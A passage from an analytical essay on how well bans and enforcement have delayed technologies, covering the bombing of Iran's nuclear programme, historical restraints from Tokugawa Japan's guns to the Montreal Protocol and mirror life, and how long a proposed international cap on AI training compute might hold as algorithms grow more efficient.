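Iran doesn't seem to have restarted immediately. On 27 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 his agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The caption of a satellite photograph published with Dumbacher's article seems to contradict him. It describes repair and reconstruction at Isfahan in January 2026, including new structures over damaged areas. Those structures might only have hidden people salvaging equipment, so both descriptions could be partly right.

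Iran may be holding back because its leaders expect any new plant to be bombed too. Eisenstadt argued that they had reason to wait because Israeli intelligence had penetrated the regime, Iran couldn't defend its airspace, and a new arsenal would be vulnerable to sabotage. If they are waiting for those reasons, the strikes have delayed Iran for longer than the physical damage alone would suggest, but the extra delay will last only as long as they believe the threat. It's also possible that Iran isn't waiting and is rebuilding somewhere else.

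### What the inspectors can't see

As far as anyone knows, the bombing left most of Iran's enriched uranium intact. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by Albright's institute that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest believed to be at Natanz. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

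Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. If a plant could remove 988 of the other atoms, 7 of the remaining 12 would be uranium-235, or 58 per cent. Removing only four more would leave 7 in 8, or 88 per cent. Real centrifuges don't pick out atoms one by one, but the principle is the same. The strikes destroyed the centrifuges but left most of the enriched uranium.

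An enforcer would have to account for almost all of Iran's partly enriched uranium. A bomb would take roughly a tenth of the stock, so even if inspectors found 90 per cent, the remainder might be enough for a weapon. Iran would still need working centrifuges to finish the enrichment, but it may have some. In 2021, four years before the bombing, the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

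Iran may even have an enrichment plant that nobody bombed. It declared the new plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's attack began that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. In a confidential report in November 2026, the agency said it didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

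Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported in June that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected visits to go ahead after Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. But Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the agency had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had been without continuous knowledge of Iran's uranium for a year and a half.

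Fuhrmann and Kreps foresaw much of this in 2012. They expected an attack on Iran to achieve little because its facilities were scattered, some might be secret, and Iran had the people to rebuild. They were wrong about the scattered facilities, since the attackers put every known enrichment plant out of action, including one under a mountain. The outcome is still in doubt because of the hidden material and the possible hidden plant.

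Ramberg (2012) concluded from Iraq that air power can slow a determined country but that "it takes personnel on the ground to finish the job". After 1991 Iraq had to admit inspectors because it had lost a war and wanted relief from sanctions. Iran's government survived both rounds of bombing, although its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, did not. In July 2026, with American strikes continuing, US intelligence analysts thought the attacks were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

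The delay has also seriously harmed the states enforcing it. Iran severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and set off a global energy crisis. Six months into the war, Lior Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that it was draining American military stocks and political support. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported that by September a new report had raised alarm about another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

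## What have bans and treaties achieved?

Laws, treaties and agreements among scientists restrict technologies far more often than bombing does. Such limits have delayed some technologies by decades and greatly reduced the use of others, but people have got around nearly all of them. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviewed more than a dozen, from Canada's ban on margarine to controls on nuclear weapons, and found that none worked completely. The most successful limits have covered things that few people badly wanted, or that people could replace with something nearly as good.

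### Two lists of technologies left alone

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology. He rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case might apply to advanced AI. The ratings are his own judgement, and he says many of the cases need much more work.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, uses broad criteria to choose its cases. It includes the flying shuttle, which weavers did without for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, and mechanised sawmills, which English investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases are closer to deliberate restraint. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was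 never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they began or considered.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed but forget the weapons that nobody built. When a state gives up a technology, they tend to assume it would never have worked.

But sometimes that assumption is right. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also held very little energy, which could explain the decline on its own. In 1963 the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then dropped the idea as communications satellites proved more useful. We learn little from cases like these about whether people can resist a technology that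 works. Many of the other cases involve only one or two countries, whose restraint doesn't keep the world below a threshold if their neighbours carry on.

AI Impacts has a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't count. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers have investigated:

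| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main source of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grows into national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid pandemic | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

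Bans on human genetic engineering and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, are on a longer list of cases that AI Impacts hasn't investigated.

The three cases suggest that a limit on using a technology can also stop people from improving it. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition grew around 1970. With fewer reactors to build, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the high costs then discouraged new orders. Geoengineering has a similar problem, because opponents say nobody has shown it to be safe but also oppose the experiments that might show it.

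Restraint that depends on a taboo can end quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

It is also unclear how tempted anyone was, because an action worth trillions of dollars to the world may be worth only billions to anyone in a position to take it. For example, a vaccine that arrived a month earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

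A limit that binds the leaders in a field can also hold back foreign rivals for a while, even if those rivals don't adopt it, because they have less to copy. Russia and China relaxed their rules during the pandemic and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts argues that these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

### The guns Japan kept

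Maas's list includes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868. If it had happened, it would be the best historical example of a society giving up a weapon it had mastered.

The story that Japan gave up guns comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese gunsmiths soon copied and improved them. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, guns had overtaken swords by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese abandoned them for more than 200 years. The reviewer called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

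Japanese historians have rejected this account since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that a 1588 order to disarm peasants mentioned guns, but officials mostly used it to stop peasants from carrying swords, which were a mark of the warrior class. In part of one domain, peasants owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In another domain, peasants had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while warriors had 200. After a rebellion in 1637 and 1638, a local lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back.

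Samurai Archives cites estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation at any time. It draws on the historian David Howell, who argues that country people came to regard guns as farm equipment. Officials put identical guns into separate categories, some for hunting and others for scaring boar away from crops. In the 1720s the government encouraged farmers to use guns.

The Japanese gave up shooting one another more than they gave up guns. Enomoto gives several reasons for this. The country's rulers had ended more than a century of civil war, and they settled disputes that villages had once fought over. An order of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in a village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither side would fire on the other. Villages controlled their own guns, and one village took a gun away from a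 man his neighbours thought selfish.

This is encouraging for people who want to control how a technology is used, but it doesn't show that a civilisation can be kept from having the technology, because anyone who wanted to fight with guns still had guns and people who could shoot.

Japan did stop improving its guns. Japanese gunsmiths knew about flintlocks, which had replaced matchlocks in Europe, but rarely made any. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes an argument that the government had no need to produce firearms once regional lords couldn't get them. That overstates how scarce guns were, since at least one lord had to keep 80 ready for the government's wars. But with no war to fight and little foreign contact, nobody had much reason to pay for a better gun.

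That changed when American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. In the 1860s the shogunate and its opponents bought modern rifles from abroad, and the shogunate fell in 1868. By 1880 the army had adopted a rifle of Japanese design. After two centuries of stagnation, Japan caught up in less than thirty years because it could buy foreign weapons and learn from foreign experts. An isolated country can stay behind for a very long time without much enforcement, but only until a more advanced country makes contact.

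### Britain tries to keep its machines at home

For almost 150 years, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from foreign rivals. Parliament banned the export of stocking-making machines in the 1690s, and in 1718 it outlawed recruiting skilled workers to go abroad. Later laws covered tools and machines for making textiles, metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied the government's records from 1780 onwards and found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite officials' ingenuity.

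Skilled emigrants were hard to stop because they could carry what they knew in their heads, where customs officers couldn't find it. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 without any drawings and later set up the country's first successful water-powered cotton-spinning mill, in Rhode Island. Another emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, got his cutlery tools out by lying under oath. He justified this to customs officers in Boston by quoting a poet who blamed false oaths on the people who demanded them.

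In 1824, Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers leaving Britain. *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)* (Bensimon, 2019) describes how hundreds of lacemakers from the East Midlands moved to northern France to sell there without paying duties or smugglers. They still bought their machinery and hired workers in Britain.

Machines were easier to search for than skills, but they got out of the country too. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports a complaint from February 1825 that customs officers could hardly tell forbidden machinery from what was allowed. By June, according to Hansard, smugglers were exporting machinery of all kinds "very extensively".

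According to Hansard, William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade, told the House of Commons in August 1843 how exporters evaded Britain's ban on exporting machinery. They took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. Customs officers could seize only certain parts, which were worthless without the rest, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them anyway. The law covered old and clumsy machines but left out valuable new ones. Export licences created another loophole, because exporters sent out licensed machinery in pieces over time and officers struggled to check whether each piece belonged to the order.

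The ban made machinery more expensive abroad. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers had once paid 50 per cent more for it than their British competitors, and still paid 20 to 30 per cent more. But the ban's own supporters estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods. On those figures, the ban had once raised a foreign manufacturer's costs by at most 2.5 per cent, and by then raised them by at most 1.5 per cent.

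The ban also encouraged foreigners to build their own machines. Belgium's machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was a boom year. In Zurich, manufacturers stopped making cotton machinery after Britain relaxed its controls, because they couldn't compete with Lancashire. An export ban can therefore help create the foreign industry it is meant to prevent. Gladstone was arguing for repeal and so had reason to make the law look useless, but Jeremy's research supports him on enforcement. Parliament repealed the ban that month.

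Gladstone conceded that the ban had seemed to protect Britain's monopoly for some time. At best, it delayed Britain's rivals, and we can't tell how much it contributed to the monopoly, because Britain also had cheap coal and a large skilled workforce.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026) lists them as Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, compared with about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

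The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The five members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament in return for the other members' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

Kennedy's fears aren't a reliable guide to what would have happened without the treaty, because he was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests and some of the countries that worried him might have stopped anyway. By Maas's count, 31 to 38 states began or considered a nuclear weapons programme. Ten of them, or between 26 and 32 per cent, built weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own.

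Stopping the rest would be a very good result for most policies, but to hold a ceiling for a thousand years, an authority would have to stop well over 99 per cent of attempts. The comparison is rough, because considering a bomb isn't the same as attempting to build one, and several states built theirs before the treaty existed. But India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea built their first bombs after 1970. That is about one new nuclear state every 14 years, and at that rate the chance of a century without another would be below 0.1 per cent. The rate may have fallen, since no other state is known to have built its first bomb since North Korea's first test in 2006.

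The treaty is only part of the reason that countries have gone without nuclear weapons. Sandberg thinks that political pressure has mattered more than legal restrictions, and that it worked because the materials and equipment are hard to obtain. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work on nuclear weapons. It also promised to defend many of its allies, including West Germany and Japan, which gave them a substitute for nuclear weapons of their own.

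Membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't prevent cheating, as Iraq showed in the 1980s, and any member can legally leave by giving three months' notice. Countries review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the main cause. Countries couldn't agree on a paragraph that discussed Iran's breaches of the treaty and stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons.

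The conference's president called the third failure to agree on a document "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty is still in force and binds its members without the document. The danger is gradual, because inspections and sanctions depend on governments' willingness to act together, and each failure gives them less reason to expect it of one another.

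### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons, and nearly every country has joined. But it does not require routine inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that held the treaty's official documents. In the early 1970s, at about the time it signed, it began to expand its biological weapons programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

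In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected a leak. Outsiders learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention throughout its almost 17 years as a member.

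Vats that grow germs for a weapon look much like vats that grow them for a vaccine, so satellites couldn't have told them apart. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating, although the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. Without inspections, the Americans had no good way to prove that they had.

No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. But the United States gave up its own before the treaty existed, partly because they were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The treaty has mostly worked on governments that weren't very tempted. Sandberg credits the strong taboo against the weapons with slowing their spread, though he thinks the risk may be growing. If technology makes biological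 weapons easier to build or aim, the taboo will be harder to maintain, and there are no inspectors to support it.

### The gas that came back

The Montreal Protocol has a much better record. In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Governments agreed on the protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. They have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

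Companies could give up CFCs because they could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. Richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change, and treaty members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. One popular family of substitutes later turned out to warm the climate strongly, so in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those too.

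Production of CFC-11, one of the most damaging of these gases, was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 American government scientists reported that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes higher than before, so somebody was probably making it again.

Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese factories using it to make insulating foam, because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 an international team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the increase.

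The return of CFC-11 production may be the closest real example of a technology coming back after the whole world had given it up. The enforcers noticed and stopped most of it, which is what repeated suppression requires. But they had an advantage that few authorities would have, because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists could detect cheating without entering a factory. Even so, the scientists took about six years to report it, and they never located much of the rest because there were too few monitoring stations.

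The delay did little harm. The extra emissions were about 4 per cent of the late-1980s peak and probably set back the ozone layer's recovery by a few years at most. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with how much people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. An authority that found a secret superintelligence or nuclear arsenal six years late probably could not undo the breach.

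### Two things that hardly anyone has tried

Some limits apply to technologies that barely exist. Sandberg gives the example of lasers designed to blind soldiers. Governments banned them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, so nobody had to give anything up. But such limits are hard to judge, because we can't tell whether they work or whether nobody has seriously tried to develop the technology.

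Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, sperm or egg, so a child can pass the change on to later generations. More than 70 countries prohibit doctors from using it to start a pregnancy, but no worldwide treaty does. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the next year, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. These are the only known births from heritable gene editing.

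He Jiankui needed only an ordinary genetics laboratory and a few cooperative doctors to create the first gene-edited babies, so regulators would have to monitor a great many fertility clinics to be sure of stopping another attempt. So far, weak demand has probably done more than the laws to prevent one. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already screen their embryos and choose one without it. Screening would be a less satisfying substitute if editing became safe and parents wanted to give their children traits that neither of them had. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to research the safety of embryo editing. American law effectively prevents clinical trials, but a company could try to run them in another country.

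Mirror life would be much more dangerous. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that people's immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants.

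A group of scientists argued that nobody should make a mirror cell, which they thought was at least ten years away. Some of them had hoped to make one, including Kate Adamala, who had been working towards it and stopped. As far as anyone knows, the restraint has held. It depends mainly on the decisions of scientists and their funders, since no treaty specifically bans mirror life.

There is little temptation to build a mirror cell for now. Mirror-image molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Building one would also take rare skills and unusual materials from a few suppliers. But biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch, for good reasons, and their methods could later help someone build a mirror cell. Researchers disagree about how much of this work to restrict. For example,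 a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help make drugs but would also be a major step towards a mirror bacterium.

### Suppression or delay?

Four things help explain why some of these limits held better than others:

| Limit | Temptation | Visible precursors? | Substitutes | Outside rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Low during a long peace | Yes, but guns were already common | Courts and strong rulers made fighting less necessary | Almost none until 1853 |
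| British machines | High | Not once exporters took them apart | Machines from Belgium and elsewhere | Many |
| Nuclear weapons | High for threatened states | Mostly | A powerful ally's protection | Nine armed states, four of them outside the treaty |
| Biological weapons | Low for most armies | No | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Secret violators |
| CFCs | Moderate, to save money | No, but the gas is detectable in the air | Good ones | None, since every country joined |
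| Heritable gene editing | Low so far | No | Embryo screening | Countries with weak or unclear laws |
| Mirror life | Low | Fairly visible for now | Mirror molecules made by chemists | None known |

Only the nuclear and ozone treaties come close to repeated suppression, because their enforcers keep looking for new violations and responding to them. Nuclear enforcers can find many of the precursors to weapons, but they have failed to detect or stop some determined states. Enforcers of the ozone treaty have done better at suppressing chemicals that users could replace at modest cost.

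Britain's ban at best delayed the technology. Japan had a long lull in weapons development, and its rulers never had to stop a rival from developing better guns. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on restraint and has little enforcement. The limits on mirror life have so far postponed its arrival. AI Impacts considers postponing a technology's arrival easier than stopping its spread once it exists. Heritable gene editing has already happened, so the limits on it can only keep others from repeating it.

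Sandberg reaches similar conclusions from his wider set of cases. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people want the technology badly and can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. In the 1990s, for example, the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily copy the software across borders.

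He also finds that bans affect open research more than secret use. Decades of laws against recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific study of them but left them widely available, and criminals kept inventing new drugs and better ways to make them. Closing public laboratories to enforce a ceiling would slow progress towards the forbidden technology, but it would leave more of the remaining work to people who were already hiding it.

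The worldwide treaties are also young. The oldest of the three has been in force for 56 years, so none has outlasted the people who remember why governments wanted it. Sandberg expects somebody to develop cheap, easily hidden and deadly technologies sooner or later, whatever the law says. One way to reduce the number of people who try is to give them most of what they want by safer means, as the ozone treaty did. That would be harder with a weapon, because a country that wants to frighten its enemies won't accept a harmless substitute.

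## How long could a ceiling on AI hold?

A ceiling on the computing power that developers may use to train AI would probably fail within a few years if research into better methods continued. If governments could also stop most of that research, the ceiling might last for decades. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI yet, so the ceiling would have to stop people from building one for the first time rather than from rebuilding it. But chip factories, published methods and very capable models already exist, and anyone trying to get past the ceiling could start from those.

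### A treaty to cap training

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's leaders believe that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto its decisions.

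Developers train an AI model by making chips carry out an enormous number of operations, such as single additions and multiplications. The treaty's main measure is a compute cap, a legal limit on how many operations a training run may use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) | Illegal |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
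| Less than 10^22 | Needs no permission |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Illegal |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, which is a hundred times the upper cap.

Inspectors would enforce the cap by keeping track of chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep their chips at a declared site under constant monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster that size could go unmonitored, but running at half its top speed, it would take about a week to do 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the upper cap of 10^24.

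Scher and colleagues expect this limit to be hard to enforce. Intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. New chips would be easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

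Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and could go as far as sabotage, seizing chips and air strikes, even against countries that never joined the treaty. The proposal cites the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, though American intelligence agencies thought those strikes had delayed an Iranian bomb by only months. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large computing clusters and chip-making equipment.

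Like the AI Nanny, the treaty is meant as a delay, but it would have no end date. The authors think it might have to last for decades, until years of research had solved the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A shorter or narrower pause would achieve much less. The authors estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the limits elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

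They also admit that no government is ready to sign such a treaty and that many of their numbers are guesses. A secret state project or a country that never joined might defeat the treaty. World leaders might even fear a secret project so much that they abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

### AI since the draft

The draft lets people keep using existing models. In August 2025, the authors thought these models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, but that judgement may already be out of date.

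The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 150. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI also sees signs that AI is speeding up work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

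If existing models can do much of AI research, capping new training isn't enough. The authority would also have to monitor what people do with the models they already have. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that this might be prohibitively difficult, because developers may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Barnett, who wrote the treaty with three others, recommends stopping before anyone trains a model that can do much of this research.

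### How a fixed cap wears away

The cap limits computing power because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount they need falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that now takes 10^26 operations will fit under a cap of *K* operations after *t* years, where

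***t* = log(10^26 / *K*) / log *r***

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a rate taken from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying within the upper cap after 4.2 years, and could do so without needing anyone's permission after 8.4 years.

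Newer estimates are mostly higher. A month after the draft appeared, Scher estimated in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability had been falling between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how he combined the results. He used the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level with the least computing power, and expected about a 20-fold fall over the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

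| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Fits under 10^24 after | Fits under 10^22 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold (the draft's figure) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50-fold (high end) | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

These figures are very uncertain because companies often don't publish how much computing power they use. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate lasted a year, the computing power needed would fall more than 200 million-fold. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which can make progress look faster than it is.

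The price of using a model depends on the size of the finished model, the cost of hardware and competition between sellers, whereas the training cap limits the work that goes into making the model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, all about threefold or fourfold a year. One of them is based on the prices of using models, so their agreement is weaker evidence about a training cap than it looks.

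The coalition could lower its limits as training became more efficient, and the draft lets officials do this immediately in an emergency. But if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall below one chip within about fifteen months. At threefold a year, that would take about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could do that, and think it would be wrong to try. The ban would then cover ordinary goods, as the ban on glass does in Bostrom's easy nukes story.

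Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would need, so 10^26 operations is only a convenient starting point. If methods become ten times more efficient each year, the cap would last two years longer for a model that would take 10^28 operations with today's methods, and it would fail sooner for one that would take fewer than 10^26.

### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

A cap might last longer than the table suggests, because some past efficiency gains may have depended on ever larger training runs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that developers roughly quadrupled the computing power of their largest runs each year for a decade. That makes it hard to tell whether efficiency rose because researchers kept finding new methods or because a few methods worked better as the runs grew.

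*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the second explanation. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. By Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues at larger scales, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from just two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, researchers may have mistaken the growing benefits of an old idea for a steady supply of new ones.

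A cap would stop those benefits from growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help at any scale contributed only about a 2.6-fold gain, or 9 per cent a year. If progress slowed to that rate, the upper cap would last about 50 years and the lower one about 100.

That is probably too optimistic. The experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used no more than 10^18 operations, and its conclusions about large models assume the same trend holds for runs 100,000 times bigger. The experiments also didn't test the effect of better training data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for much of the progress. Epoch AI points out that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training runs, which is hard to explain if progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta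 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much more a fixed amount of training could achieve each year, and its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest.

Existing models could also make a cap easier to get around. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. In Epoch AI's example, a small language model kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with about 3 per cent of the computing power. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of these are free to download. People could still distil them after the treaty took effect. Distillation alone, though, only helps developers approach the larger model's ability.

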